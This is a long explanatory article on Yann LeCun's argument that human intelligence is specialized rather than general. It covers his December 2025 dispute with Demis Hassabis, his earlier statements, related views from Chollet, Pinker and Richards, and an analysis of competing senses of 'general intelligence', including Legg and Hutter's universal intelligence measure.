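# Yann LeCun's argument that human intelligence is specialized, not general

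## The exchange of December 2025 and what LeCun claimed

Yann LeCun, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, was chief AI scientist at Meta until late 2025. He holds that human intelligence is specialized, because built-in structure and past selection have made humans good at a limited set of tasks and poor at almost everything else. If he is right, "artificial general intelligence" is the wrong name for AI's most famous goal, since the usual model of a general intelligence is a human being. In December 2025, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, disputed LeCun's claim on the social network X. Elon Musk sided with Hassabis, and LeCun replied with a mathematical argument.

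### Terms and positions

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no settled definition. People mostly use the term for AI that can do, or can learn to do, whatever humans can. Sullivan (2025), in *Is the quest for artificial general intelligence misguided?*, a press report from the week of LeCun's remarks, defined it as AI systems "as smart as human beings at a wide array of tasks". LeCun prefers the phrase "human-level AI", which means AI as good as humans in every domain where humans are good. The two phrases can easily describe the same machine. LeCun objects to the word "general" because it suggests that such a machine, or the human it matches, could turn to any problem.

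A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained on vast amounts of text to predict the next word or word fragment. LLMs underlie the leading AI products, and how far the method can go is a separate, ongoing dispute. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* describes an earlier debate in which LeCun argued that LLMs alone could not reach AGI. Adam Brown, a DeepMind researcher, disagreed, arguing that simple next-word prediction, on a large enough scale, gives rise to complexity that people perceive as understanding.

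LeCun's own hopes rest on world models, which are internal models that predict how the world will change, including in response to actions, so that a system can simulate an action before taking it. In a February 2025 talk in Paris, which Language Log's *AMI not AGI* transcribes, he described them as "basically mental models of how the world works". LeCun left Meta in November 2025, according to Kahn's *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is* (2026), and founded Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs to learn such models from video. He wants to predict at a more abstract level, closer to objects and concepts, whereas some video systems try to predict every pixel of the next frame. In December he was raising $585 million for the company at a valuation of $3 billion, according to a Financial Times report that Sullivan cites.

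Hassabis, a Nobel laureate, co-founded DeepMind and leads the development of Google's Gemini models. He thinks AGI is a sound goal and fairly near. In January 2026 he put the chance of reaching it within the decade at 50%, though not with models built exactly like those of the time. Days before the exchange, Bouchard's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed for AGI* (2025) listed the abilities that Hassabis considered missing. Among them were world models and continual learning, the ability to keep learning from moment to moment instead of only when a developer trains a new version.

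Hassabis and LeCun agreed more about the state of the technology than their posts might suggest. Both thought that existing LLMs fell short of human intelligence and that world models were part of what was needed. They disagreed about whether the human mind, the standard for judging machines, should be called "general". Both also had a stake in the debate. Hassabis runs a laboratory committed to AGI, and LeCun was seeking investors for a company based on the view that most of the industry has taken the wrong approach.

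### From the podcast to the posts

The dispute began with remarks LeCun made in the 15 December 2025 episode of *The Information Bottleneck*, an AI podcast. He said that "there is no such thing as general intelligence" and called the concept "complete BS". He argued that it makes no sense because people use it to mean human-level intelligence, and human intelligence is "super specialized". A clip of these remarks appeared on X on 16 December and led to the exchange with Hassabis.

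In parts of the same conversation that the clip's audience may have missed, LeCun described intelligence as the ability to predict the consequences of one's actions and use those predictions to plan. He also dismissed forecasts of AGI within a year or two as delusional. That view is separate from his objection to the word "general", since someone could think human-level machines are a year away and still agree that the word is wrong for them.

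LeCun meant that humans are specialized as a species. On his view, even a person who mastered both singing and astrophysics would stay within the narrow range of things that human brains do well. Some early coverage took him to mean that individual people specialize in different work. The Deep View's *Demis vs. LeCun* explained the claim by pointing out that nobody expects the singer Ariana Grande to be an astrophysicist, or the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson to sing in *Wicked*.

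On 20 December, before Hassabis wrote anything, Sullivan reported that many people in AI and neuroscience disagreed with LeCun. They said humans can be generalists without being the best at every task, especially when the comparison is with a calculator, which excels at one thing and does nothing else.

Hassabis replied on Monday 22 December. He wrote that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, a technical term for the ability to act well across all computable environments. He called brains "extremely general". The Decoder, which quotes the post at greatest length, reports that he first conceded that any finite, practical system has to specialize to some degree in the kind of problem it is learning. He connected this with the no free lunch theorem, the result that no learning or search method beats another when averaged over all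 possible problems. But he held that a general system's architecture could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data, and that human brains and the large AI models approximate such a system.

Hassabis then responded to LeCun's favourite example, chess. On the podcast LeCun had offered it as proof of human limits, saying "We suck" because people lack the speed and memory to search the tree of possible moves. Hassabis found it more telling that humans invented chess, along with the rest of modern civilization "from science to 747s". Magnus Carlsen, the Norwegian grandmaster, may not play strictly optimal chess, with finite memory and limited time for each move, but Hassabis was impressed that brains which evolved for hunting and gathering can play like that at all.

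Musk shared Hassabis's post and wrote only "Demis is right", without giving an argument. His endorsement did much to turn a technical disagreement into a news story, and Benzinga put it in the headline *Elon Musk Backs Demis Hassabis In Dispute With Meta's Yann LeCun*.

LeCun's reply, also of 22 December, was longer and calmer than the podcast. He called the disagreement largely one of vocabulary. He objects to using "general" to mean "human-level" because, he said, humans are extremely specialized. He accepted part of Hassabis's theoretical point, that a human brain is in principle Turing-complete, meaning it could carry out any computation given unlimited time and memory. But he argued that when time and memory are limited, the brain is hopelessly inefficient at most computational problems. He also estimated, starting from the number of fibres in the optic nerve, how few of all possible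 functions a brain could ever represent.

Hassabis posted at 13:36 and Musk at 18:09 Universal Time on 22 December 2025, though some accounts wrongly place the exchange in January 2026. These times come from the addresses of their posts, since the address of each post on X contains a number that encodes when it was posted. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) lists both addresses in its references.

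LeCun did give several interviews in January, which may explain the confusion, but they were mainly about Meta and LLMs. Language Log's *Chomsky and the origins of AI research* quotes from one in the Financial Times of 2 January, about his departure from Meta and the limits of language models. In it he also called Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's superintelligence work, "inexperienced". Semafor's *AI 'godfather' LeCun slights Meta's superintelligence chief Wang* (2026) covered the remark a few days later.

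Both men spoke that month at the World Economic Forum in Davos, in separate sessions. Hassabis defined AGI there as a system with all the cognitive capabilities humans have, "and I mean all", including the creativity of the greatest scientists and artists. LeCun objects to this usage because it treats the human range as the measure of generality. In the remarks Kahn reports, however, LeCun talked about the physical world rather than the term. LLMs have done so well "because language is easy", he said, but systems that pass the bar exam and write code have not led to domestic robots.

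The fullest statement of LeCun's side is a February 2026 paper by Goldfeder, LeCun and two co-authors. Its first numbered position is that human intelligence "is not general in any meaningful way", and the paper answers the December critics directly. It departs from the record of the exchange in two places. It credits Musk as well as Hassabis with the objection about universal intelligence, though Musk's post was only three words long. LeCun had also accepted in December that the brain is Turing-complete in theory, but the paper grants this only for the sake of argument and calls it "far from an obvious fact".

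### The argument in five claims

LeCun's claim that "there is no such thing as general intelligence" is about humans and implies no limit on what machines can do. He expects AI to reach human level through world models, and Goldfeder and colleagues want it to go beyond human level, including at useful tasks that people cannot perform at all. LeCun did not lay out his argument in steps on the podcast or on X, but his remarks there and the February paper together make five claims.

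1. Evolution shaped human abilities for the physical and social world. LeCun allows that people are good at some physical tasks and very good at social interaction. Goldfeder and colleagues put this down to selection for survival, and support it with Moravec's paradox, the observation that computers struggle with what people find easy, such as walking, and do well at much that people find hard, such as chess. On their reading walking feels easy because our ancestors' lives depended on it. It is not a simple task, as anyone who has tried to build a walking robot knows.

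2. Machines and other animals beat humans at many tasks. A chess program defeats any human player, and a calculator does arithmetic faster and more accurately than a person. Some animals find their way by echolocation, which humans cannot do at a high level. The February paper presses the chess example as far as it will go and asks whether Carlsen is "actually any good at chess". By human standards he is, the authors answer, and by the standard of the best programs he is not.

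3. Humans seem general to themselves only because they cannot conceive of the problems they miss. The problems people can grasp are the ones they can think of, LeCun said on the podcast, "and vice versa". A person who surveys every problem that comes to mind will find that humans can make some headway on nearly all of them, and will conclude that human intelligence is general. But the survey covers only what a human mind could bring up. LeCun calls the resulting impression an illusion.

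4. A brain can compute only a minute share of possible functions. A function here is a rule that gives an output for every possible input. The simplest kind, a Boolean function, assigns a yes or a no to every pattern of input bits, as when someone looks at a scene and judges whether it contains a cat. On the podcast LeCun said only that there were "lots of mathematical arguments" for his view. The reply to Hassabis supplied one, and the February paper repeats its conclusion without the figures: the space of possible functions is unimaginably vast, and humans can represent "an infinitesimal fraction" of it.

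5. So "general" is the wrong word for "human-level". To call humans general, Goldfeder and colleagues say, is to define generality by what humans can do and then to hold up humans as its best example. They find this circle in two common thoughts. One is that an ordinary educated adult can plan, move about, handle objects and reason abstractly, which looks like a very broad repertoire. The other is that people can train for any occupation, from medicine to plumbing. The authors admire both abilities and object only to the label.

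Some of these claims are easier to test with examples than others. Anyone can check the cases of chess and echolocation, but humans understand both tasks, so they cannot show that there are problems beyond human conception. Nobody could give an example of such a problem, because describing it would require conceiving of it. The mathematical argument counts possible functions, so it needs no examples. If the count is sound, it shows that the functions a brain cannot compute vastly outnumber those it can, whether or not anyone can say what any of them is for. The claim about the word "general" is a different kind of claim, since a reader could accept the other four and still think that a mind able to learn both medicine and plumbing should be called general.

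## Earlier statements of the same view, 2019 to 2025

LeCun had been making most of this argument for more than six years when Hassabis disputed it. In April 2017 he used the term AGI himself, saying that researchers were "still quite far from building artificial general intelligence", as Castellanos (2017) reported in *Facebook AI Chief Yann LeCun Says Machines Are Decades Away From Matching*. He had come to object to the term by the summer of 2019.

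### The 2019 interview

LeCun made much of the December argument in *Yann LeCun*, a Lex Fridman Podcast interview that *On the Differences between Human and Machine Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2021) dates to 31 August 2019. He said he disliked the term AGI "because it implies that human intelligence is general", calling it "very, very specialized" instead. He began to add that humans are "only slightly more general than" something else, but Fridman interrupted. The unfinished remark suggests that LeCun thought of generality as a matter of degree, a milder position than denying that it exists.

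Fridman's objection was close to the one Hassabis would make in 2025. He was impressed that people can learn in so many different domains and combine what they learn, even if they are not "arbitrarily general". LeCun answered with what he called a "quasi mathematical demonstration", based on the roughly one million fibres that run from each eye to the brain. He imagined a device that scrambled the fibres, and argued that the visual cortex, the part of the brain that processes sight, could never learn to see as well through it. He also argued that the visual cortex can compute only a "tiny sliver" of the possible yes-or-no judgements about a million on-off signals, and concluded that "we are ridiculously specialized".

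Fridman still thought the brain was impressively adaptable. LeCun replied that it only looks that way because "we can't imagine tasks that are outside of our comprehension", an illusion he described again in December 2025. He added that physicists use the term heat, or entropy, for what people cannot know about a system. When Fridman suggested dropping the word "general", LeCun proposed "human level" instead.

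Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, cited this interview as evidence that humans are not general intelligences, but he drew a different conclusion about the term "AGI". He defined a general agent as one that can learn anything any other agent can learn. Humans do not meet this definition, because machines can already do things that no unaided person can, such as predicting from a picture of someone's retina whether that person smokes. He therefore kept "AGI" as a term for AI well beyond human level, equivalent to superintelligence. LeCun's premise about humans does not by itself show that the term is useless, since people may only have been applying it to the wrong kind of AI.

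### From a Facebook post to the name of a project

Yampolskiy quotes a press report of 2 May 2020 in which LeCun already says that "there is no such thing as general intelligence", the sentence that later set off the December dispute. LeCun was happy to talk instead about rat-level, cat-level, dog-level or human-level intelligence.

LeCun made the point again in May 2022, in a Facebook post about the significance of recent progress in AI. *AGI vs. Human-Level AI* (Choe, 2022) reproduces the post, which lists what LeCun considered "a few obvious facts". The first, numbered zero, is that there is no such thing as AGI, and that though human-level AI may be a useful goal, "even humans are specialized". The other six concern progress, and none of them depends on item zero. LeCun argued that larger models help but will not be enough, that some basic concepts are missing, and that nobody can predict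 when human-level AI will arrive because nobody knows how many concepts are missing. Choe agreed with most of the post but complained that it left out evolution, which had produced intelligence.

In his slides for a talk at MIT, LeCun denied that AGI exists but predicted that machines would eventually surpass humans in every domain where humans are intelligent. Most people would call such machines AGI, or something more advanced.

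In January 2024 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, announced that AGI was now one of the company's central goals, which made the term awkward for LeCun. LeCun told TIME on 26 January that he hated the term because human intelligence is "not general at all", and described the mission of Meta's fundamental research team as human-level intelligence. But he admitted that it was too late to change the term, calling it "a battle I've lost". Later in the interview he used "AGI" himself to mean human-level AI.

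He was just as relaxed about labels in his 2024 conversation with Lex Fridman (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*, Lex Fridman Podcast), referring to "AGI or human-level AI or AMI, whatever you want to call it". He also gave a different argument, defining intelligence as "a collection of skills and an ability to acquire new skills efficiently". Each kind of creature has its own collection, he argued, so no single number can rank them. He said IQ tests work roughly for people because people are fairly alike, but orangutans are smarter than humans in many of the ways that matter for survival in a forest. According to The New Atlantis, the technology writer Kevin Kelly has similarly argued that intelligence has more than one dimension and that humans "do not have general purpose minds".

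The claim that nobody can rank two kinds of mind goes further than saying that humans are specialized. It would leave "smarter than a human" without a clear meaning, yet LeCun often makes such comparisons. In the same conversation he predicted that AI would first be "as smart as a cat" and that researchers would then make it more intelligent. He could reconcile the claim with these comparisons by comparing minds one skill at a time, as the MIT slides do by domain, but he did not do so in that conversation.

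By October 2024, Meta had adopted the name Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) internally. That month LeCun recommended the name to an audience at Columbia University, as Currin (2024) reported in *Meta’s Yann LeCun Asks How AIs will Match — and Exceed — Human-level Intelligence*. He also gave a minimal version of his argument that the generality of human intelligence is an illusion, which was that the problems we can imagine are the problems we can imagine. This is a tautology, and it supports a conclusion about humans only if we add the premise that there are a great many problems we cannot imagine.

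In the Paris talk of February 2025, transcribed by Language Log, LeCun explained why Meta used the name "advanced machine intelligence" (AMI) instead of AGI. He said human intelligence is "actually quite specialized", so AGI is "kind of a misnomer". Meta pronounced AMI as a word because *ami* is French for "friend". The project aimed to build systems that learn world models from sensory input, remember, plan and reason, and that are safe by design rather than through later fine-tuning. LeCun disliked "general" because it implies something about how many kinds of problem a system can handle, which "advanced" does not. He later kept the name for his own company. The technology podcast AI Inside subtitled its April 2025 interview, *Yann LeCun* (2025), "Human Intelligence is not General Intelligence".

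LeCun made the same attack on AGI in 2019, as Facebook's chief AI scientist, and again in 2024, when his employer had just embraced the term. His interest in attracting investors therefore cannot explain why he came to believe it, though it may help to explain how loudly he said it in December 2025.

### Chollet, Pinker and Richards

François Chollet, who created the Keras neural network library, denied in 2017 that general intelligence exists, before LeCun is on record as doing so. In his essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*, he disputed the idea that an AI slightly better than humans could design a better AI, and so on until machines far surpassed people. Chollet argued that intelligence is always specific to a problem and a situation. He wrote that an octopus's intelligence is specialized in being an octopus, and a human's "in the problem of being human". He doubted that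 a newborn human brain could learn to control an octopus's body, because the brain has built-in expectations of hands that grab and eyes on a moving head.

That thought experiment resembles LeCun's scrambled nerve, since in both a brain fails because its inputs or outputs do not match its wiring. But Chollet's main reason, in his own summary quoted by Crivello in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, was that the brain is one piece of a system that includes the body, other people and culture, and that the environment holds our intelligence back. On this view, even a much better brain would not get far alone. LeCun's argument is instead about how little the brain itself can compute.

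Chollet also appealed to the no free lunch theorem, and critics thought this was the weakest part of the essay. Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, called the theorem trivial and said that citing it to show the limits of AI was "not a promising sign". Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gave a fuller answer in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). He argued that the theorem averages over every possible problem, and that most of these have no pattern to learn, whereas the real world has many patterns that can be learned.

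Yudkowsky compared several ways of predicting coin flips:

- A rule that always gives heads a 73% chance is perfect for a coin with exactly that bias and bad for most others.
- Laplace's rule of succession gives heads a probability of (M + 1)/(M + N + 2) after M heads and N tails. It needs a couple of hundred flips to do as well on the 73% coin, but it can learn any other bias too.
- A person can also notice that a sequence keeps repeating heads, tails, tails. Laplace's rule would only conclude that heads come up a third of the time.
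- Solomonoff induction, an idealized method that no real computer could carry out, would learn any sequence that a short program can generate.

None of these beats guessing when averaged over all possible sequences. But each copes with a wider range of orderly worlds than the one above it, so it makes sense to call it more general. By this measure humans are much more general than the octopus, which is why, as MIRI puts it, "we can walk on the Moon and the octopus can't".

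Chollet later accepted much of this. In a 2019 paper that Yampolskiy quotes at length, he granted that the theorem weights all problems equally and that the tasks relevant to our universe are not evenly distributed. He still thought humans were specialized, but now cited experiments as evidence. For example, people are good at finding a short route through a set of points but much worse at finding the longest one. He no longer denied that general intelligence exists, and called it "a spectrum".

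The cognitive psychologist Steven Pinker reached a similar conclusion in a 2022 debate with Aaronson about whether larger language models would lead to AGI. He considered the concept of general intelligence meaningless, and argued that definitions of AGI are either circular, like "smarter than humans in every way", or mystical, like a power to solve any problem. He took intelligence to be the use of information to attain a goal in an environment, so there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments. He expected gadgets to keep getting better, but did not expect superintelligence. LeCun's argument does not depend on this definition, because it starts from the limits of the human brain. Pinker also saw little reason to use human intelligence as a benchmark for machines, whereas LeCun made human-level AI his goal and expects machines to surpass it.

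Blake Richards, a neuroscientist at McGill University, endorsed LeCun's point in an interview the same year, but gave the no free lunch theorem as his reason. He argued that a learning algorithm that is good at some tasks must be bad at others, or else mediocre at everything, so no AI can be good at every task. Richards recognized the gap that critics had found in Chollet's essay, which is that the theorem covers all possible tasks, including bizarre ones that nobody wants done. He admitted he had no proof that a single system couldn't do all the tasks people do want done, but he suspected it couldn't and thought LeCun shared that suspicion. He expected separate systems for science, robotics and conversation, because the neural networks of the time transferred learning much better to related tasks than to distant ones.

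Richards's reason applies to every learner, including any future machine, while LeCun's is about the human brain and depends on how it is built. None of LeCun's statements quoted above, from 2019 to early 2025, mentions the theorem, which Hassabis introduced in the December exchange.

### What was new in December 2025

By August 2019, LeCun had made three of the five claims in his argument: that humans cannot see the problems they miss, that a brain computes a minute share of possible functions, and that "general" is therefore the wrong word. By 2024 he had added the comparison with other animals, using orangutans. He also mentioned chess that year, but as an example of something computers do easily. In December he used it to show how bad humans are at it. The appeal to evolution came last. In 2019 he explained specialization by the way neurons connect, and he did not state the evolutionary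 account of human abilities in full until the February 2026 paper, nearly four years after Choe had complained of its absence.

LeCun's December reply to Hassabis also corrected a figure that appears in automatic transcripts of the 2019 interview, including AI Podcast Clips' *Yann LeCun*. In the transcripts, he says there are 2^1,000,000 yes-or-no functions of a million bits, but that is the number of possible input patterns. The number of functions is two raised to that number, as he said in the reply. The transcription software may have introduced the error, but it matters because the argument would fail with the smaller figure. A million bits would be enough to specify any one of 2^1,000,000 functions, and a brain stores far more than a million bits.

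LeCun also conceded, as he had not in 2019, that the brain is Turing-complete in principle, given a trained human with unlimited pens and paper. In 2019 he had considered only what the visual cortex can do with a pattern of signals, not what a person could work out slowly by following written steps. After this concession, he could no longer say that humans are unable even in principle to solve most problems, only that they are too slow and forgetful to do so.

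## What "general" can mean, and whether LeCun confuses two meanings

Hassabis accused LeCun of confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. People in this dispute use "general" in at least five senses, and humans fit some of them much more clearly than others.

| Sense of "general" | What it means | Do humans qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Universal intelligence | Acting well across all computable environments | No, though nobody can calculate how far short they fall |
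| The human range | Doing, or learning to do, whatever humans can | Yes, by definition |
| The g factor | People's scores on different mental tests correlate | The correlation is real, but it does not measure breadth |
| Skill acquisition | Learning skills in many new domains | Yes, to a high degree but with clear limits |
| Turing-completeness in principle | Being able to carry out any computation, given unlimited time and memory | Yes, with enough pens and paper |

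### Universal intelligence

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Legg and Hutter surveyed psychologists' definitions of intelligence and condensed them into one phrase, an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Legg later co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis.

To turn the phrase into mathematics, they imagined an agent and an environment taking turns. The agent chooses an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward, a number that shows how well the agent is doing. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins land, and wins a dollar for each correct guess. With fair coins the best guess is always one head, but an intelligent player will notice if the coins are biased and guess differently. Legg and Hutter thought that almost any game, test or problem could take this form. Their measure adds up an agent's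 results across all of them:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} V_\mu^\pi$$

- $\pi$ is the agent, which could be a program or a person pushing buttons.
- $\mu$ is one environment, and $E$ is the set of all environments whose behaviour a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
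- $K(\mu)$ is the complexity of the environment, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the weight that the environment gets. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
- $\sum$ means adding up the weighted rewards over every environment in $E$, and $\Upsilon(\pi)$ is the result, the agent's universal intelligence.

The weighting strongly favours simple environments. One with a complexity of 10 bits has a weight of about one in a thousand, and one with 30 bits about one in a billion. Legg and Hutter chose it to reward agents for preferring simple explanations, as intelligence tests do. Asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, most people say 10. A more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58, but people wouldn't consider that the intelligent answer. *Measurements of collective machine intelligence* (2013) records repeated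 objections from critics that the weights should reflect how difficult an environment is.

LeCun stresses how many problems humans cannot handle, but under Legg and Hutter's formula, failing at a vast number of very complex problems barely lowers an agent's score. Legg and Hutter expected humans to do well in extremely simple environments and did not know how humans would do in complex ones. But they also called the human brain "quite specialised", since much of it processes signals from the human senses, and wondered whether some learning algorithms might score higher. Legg, who later co-founded a company with Hassabis, was therefore considering LeCun's premise twelve years before LeCun's 2019 interview.

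Goldfeder and colleagues missed this passage and cited a weaker one. They say Legg and Hutter prefer "universal intelligence" because human intelligence is "far too limited". In the 2007 paper, Legg and Hutter use "far too limited" to describe the view that machines are intelligent only when they resemble humans.

Nobody can work out a human's exact score, because no program can calculate $K$ for every environment. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) calls the measure unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly. The score also depends on which programming language defines "shortest program". Legg and Hutter considered this a minor problem, because switching between reasonable languages changes $K$ by at most a fixed number of bits. But a difference of 20 bits changes a weight by a factor of about a million, and *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence*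 (2023) calls the choice of language "highly nontrivial".

Even without a score, we can tell that humans do not act well in all computable environments, since some are far too complex for them. But *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) points out that no finite entity could achieve every possible goal in every possible environment. If "general" meant "universal", LeCun would be right that humans are not general, but the word would be useless for comparing humans with anything that could exist.

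### The human range and the g factor

If "general" means matching the human range of abilities, humans are general by definition. Hassabis cannot have meant this when he called brains "extremely general", because he would have been saying only that humans can do what humans do.

The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that the human range is a principled standard. They say that apes presumably have general intelligence too, and ask why apes are not the standard for AGI. They also see no neutral way to combine a system's strengths and weaknesses into one number, because different weightings of tasks would give very different and equally plausible results. On that view, Legg and Hutter's formula is one weighting among many. Still, they accept that chess programs and self-driving cars are narrower than humans "by almost any plausible metric of narrowness". To show that humans are specialized,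 LeCun needs more than the lack of a perfect scale, because a rough comparison can still clearly favour humans.

In psychology, "general intelligence" has an older, different meaning. The psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests seem unrelated. He called this correlation the g factor, with g for "general intelligence", and it is among the most reliable findings in the field. None of LeCun's arguments concerns differences between people, although his statement that "there is no such thing as general intelligence" would, taken literally, deny the g factor.

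The g factor does not support Hassabis's argument either, because it describes how people differ from one another, not how many kinds of problem the species can solve. A species that could do only ten things would have a g factor if members who were good at one tended to be good at the others. If every human could solve every problem equally well, there would be no g factor, because there would be no differences to correlate.

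### Learning new skills

The capacity to learn skills in many new domains is probably closest to what most people mean when they call humans general. Chollet defined this capacity precisely in 2019, two years after his essay denying that general intelligence exists. *On the Measure of Intelligence* defines a system's intelligence as its "skill-acquisition efficiency" over some range of tasks. The measure accounts for what the system knows at the start, how much practice it gets, and how far the test differs from what it practised. If two systems begin with the same knowledge and practise equally, the more intelligent one ends up with more skill.

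Chollet did not count skill alone as evidence of intelligence, because developers can produce it with built-in knowledge or enormous amounts of training data. One of his examples is OpenAI Five, which beat top players of the video game Dota 2 after 45,000 years' worth of play. When the public got access to it, players who were not champions found reliable ways to beat it within days.

He also distinguished generality from universality, six years before Hassabis accused LeCun of confusing them. By generality he meant the ability to handle entirely new tasks within the range of human experience, and by universality the ability to handle any task that anything in our universe could practically tackle. Chollet said humans have generality but not universality, and he admitted that this makes them "general" only "in a limited sense". Goldfeder and colleagues call that a contradiction in terms.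 It isn't one if generality comes in degrees, as Chollet thought, because humans can then handle a wide range of tasks, and so be general to some degree, without being able to handle every task.

Chollet explained the limits by comparing intelligence with physical fitness. People's results in running, swimming and sit-ups would probably correlate, which would suggest a physical version of the g factor. Human bodies evolved for life on the African savanna and can also climb Everest and swim the Channel, but they would die almost anywhere else in the universe. Chollet thought the mind was similar. It can learn far more than evolution prepared it for, but it is still "highly specialized" relative to all conceivable tasks. People can learn linear algebra and the piano, but they struggle to plan more than a few years ahead or to multiply ten-digit numbers in their heads. They solve packing puzzles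 well in two dimensions, worse in three, and hardly at all in four.

Some of these limits apply only to the unaided mind. Most adults can multiply ten-digit numbers with a pencil, for example. Chollet accepted that writing, tools and cooperation make humans more general, but thought the gain was incremental and left them well short of universality. *General Intelligence Is Not an Illusion*, a summary of a blog post replying to LeCun, gives such aids a larger role. It counts the ability to move reasoning into proofs, symbols and tools as part of what makes humans general, because this ability lets them work where their intuitions fail. The mathematician Maryna Viazovska's 2016 proof of the densest way to pack spheres in eight dimensions supports this, since nobody can picture eight dimensions.

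The same post accuses LeCun of covertly widening the comparison to "all possible problems across all possible universes", so that his conclusion becomes trivial. LeCun did this openly, by basing his mathematical argument on all possible functions. But the post is right that the comparison weakens his argument, because a learner can fail at most possible problems and still pick up new skills in many different domains.

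Chollet's definition has limits. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, doubts that the everyday idea of intelligence reduces to efficient learning, though it accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence. Chollet did not claim that his definition was the only correct one. For this dispute, it is enough that people learn efficiently in many domains. Even Goldfeder and colleagues agree that humans have "an incredible ability to adapt and specialize".

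### Hassabis's Turing-machine argument

Hassabis could have rested his case on that ability. Inventing chess and building 747s, which he mentioned, are good evidence for it. But the theoretical part of his post, as The Decoder quotes it, relies on something else. It makes five claims:

1. LeCun confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, so human limits do not refute human generality.
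2. Any finite system has to specialize to some degree, because of the no free lunch theorem.
3. Generality, however, means being able in theory to learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data.
4. Human brains are approximate Turing machines, and so are foundation models, the large AI models that developers adapt to many uses.
5. Brains are therefore extremely general.

A Turing machine is an imaginary computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, following a fixed table of rules. Some Turing machines are universal, meaning they can run any program written on their tape. Hassabis presumably meant this kind, since an ordinary Turing machine might do only one thing.

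The argument goes wrong between the third and fourth claims, because being able to run any program is different from being able to learn any task. A universal Turing machine runs a program that someone has to supply, whereas learning means finding a suitable program, or something equivalent, from experience. The IBM supercomputer that ran the chess program Deep Blue could have run any other program that fitted in its memory, so it was as much an approximate Turing machine as a brain is. Yet Deep Blue is a standard example of narrow AI.

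Hassabis could answer that some programs are themselves learning methods. A Turing-complete system could run one that tries every possible program, starting with the shortest, until it finds one that fits the data. With enough time, it would learn a great deal. This closes the gap in theory, but only by assuming unlimited resources, which would let very crude learners do well too. Chollet describes a simple look-up table that stores past situations and copies the response from the most similar one. Given enough examples, it could master any video game, though it would generalize very little beyond those examples. If the standard for generality is "enough time, memory and data", the table counts as general too.

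Hassabis accuses LeCun of confusing general with universal intelligence, but his own defense of human generality also undermines that charge, because it assumes unlimited resources, which remove the distinction. Legg and Hutter's formula for universal intelligence doesn't penalize slow computation, and they say they "simply do not care" whether an agent is efficient or uses an impossibly large look-up table. Under their rules, a Turing-complete person with endless paper, endless time between turns and the right instructions could follow the program of any agent that a computer could run, and would score just as highly. That person could therefore reach almost any level of universal intelligence.

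The word "approximate" also covers both a brain alone and a person with a notebook, which differ greatly. A brain on its own cannot keep track of a ten-digit multiplication, and most of its ability to do long computations comes from the paper. When LeCun conceded that humans are Turing-complete, he was careful to include the paper.

### LeCun's reply

LeCun thought that being Turing-complete in principle was of little use to the brain because it is so inefficient at most computations. He compared it to a neural network with one layer of hidden units and an output layer. Such a network can in theory approximate any function to any accuracy, but LeCun said that almost every interesting function would need an impractically large number of hidden units, which is why engineers build networks with many layers.

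Logic circuits show the same effect. Suppose a circuit has to report whether the number of ones among 30 input bits is odd. A circuit with one layer of AND gates feeding a single OR gate can do this in theory, but it needs 2^29 AND gates, more than 500 million, which is too many to be worth building. A deeper circuit that takes the bits one at a time and keeps a running answer needs fewer than two hundred gates.

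The analogy works well against Hassabis's third claim. Turing-completeness is a poor test of generality, because what a system could compute with unlimited resources reveals little about what it can do in practice. But inefficiency at most computations does not show that humans are specialized. Every finite computer, including the deep networks that LeCun recommends, is hopelessly inefficient at most computations. A system with this limit can still learn in many different domains, if its tasks have patterns it can find.

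Goldfeder and colleagues answer the charge of confusion directly. They define universal intelligence as Legg and Hutter do, and take Hassabis's "general intelligence" to mean adapting to any computable task given time and resources. They argue that humans have neither kind of intelligence, because people have finite memory, time and attention. But Hassabis assumes in his definition that these do not run out, so they are rejecting his standard rather than showing that humans fail it. There are good reasons to reject it, as the look-up table shows, but rejecting it does not prove that humans lack general intelligence.

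### A chess engine worked by hand

Someone who has never played chess could play well enough to beat Magnus Carlsen by working through a printout of a strong chess engine's code with pencil and paper, if they had instructions for carrying out each step and made no mistakes. If the engine examines a million positions before each move, and each position takes a thousand steps, then at one step per second, day and night, choosing a single move would take about 32 years. A game of 40 moves would take nearly 1,300 years.

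In the Turing-machine sense, this person can play chess better than any human in history, but most people would say the person has not learned chess. After 1,300 years of arithmetic, the person might still not know how a bishop moves, or even that the numbers represented a game. If someone changed the rules, the printout would be useless until a programmer rewrote it. Chollet attributes the intelligence to the programmer, and says that a program that merely records an engineer's solution is no more intelligent than the ink and paper of a proof. The case therefore counts against Hassabis, because the ability to follow any program does not include the ability to learn what the program does.

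Legg and Hutter would judge this case differently. It resembles the philosopher John Searle's "Chinese room", in which someone answers questions in Chinese by following rules without understanding the language. Legg and Hutter reply that only the performance of the whole system matters, so they would give the person and the printout together full credit for the chess. But they would still give the pair a low score overall, as they do Deep Blue, because the pair can only play chess.

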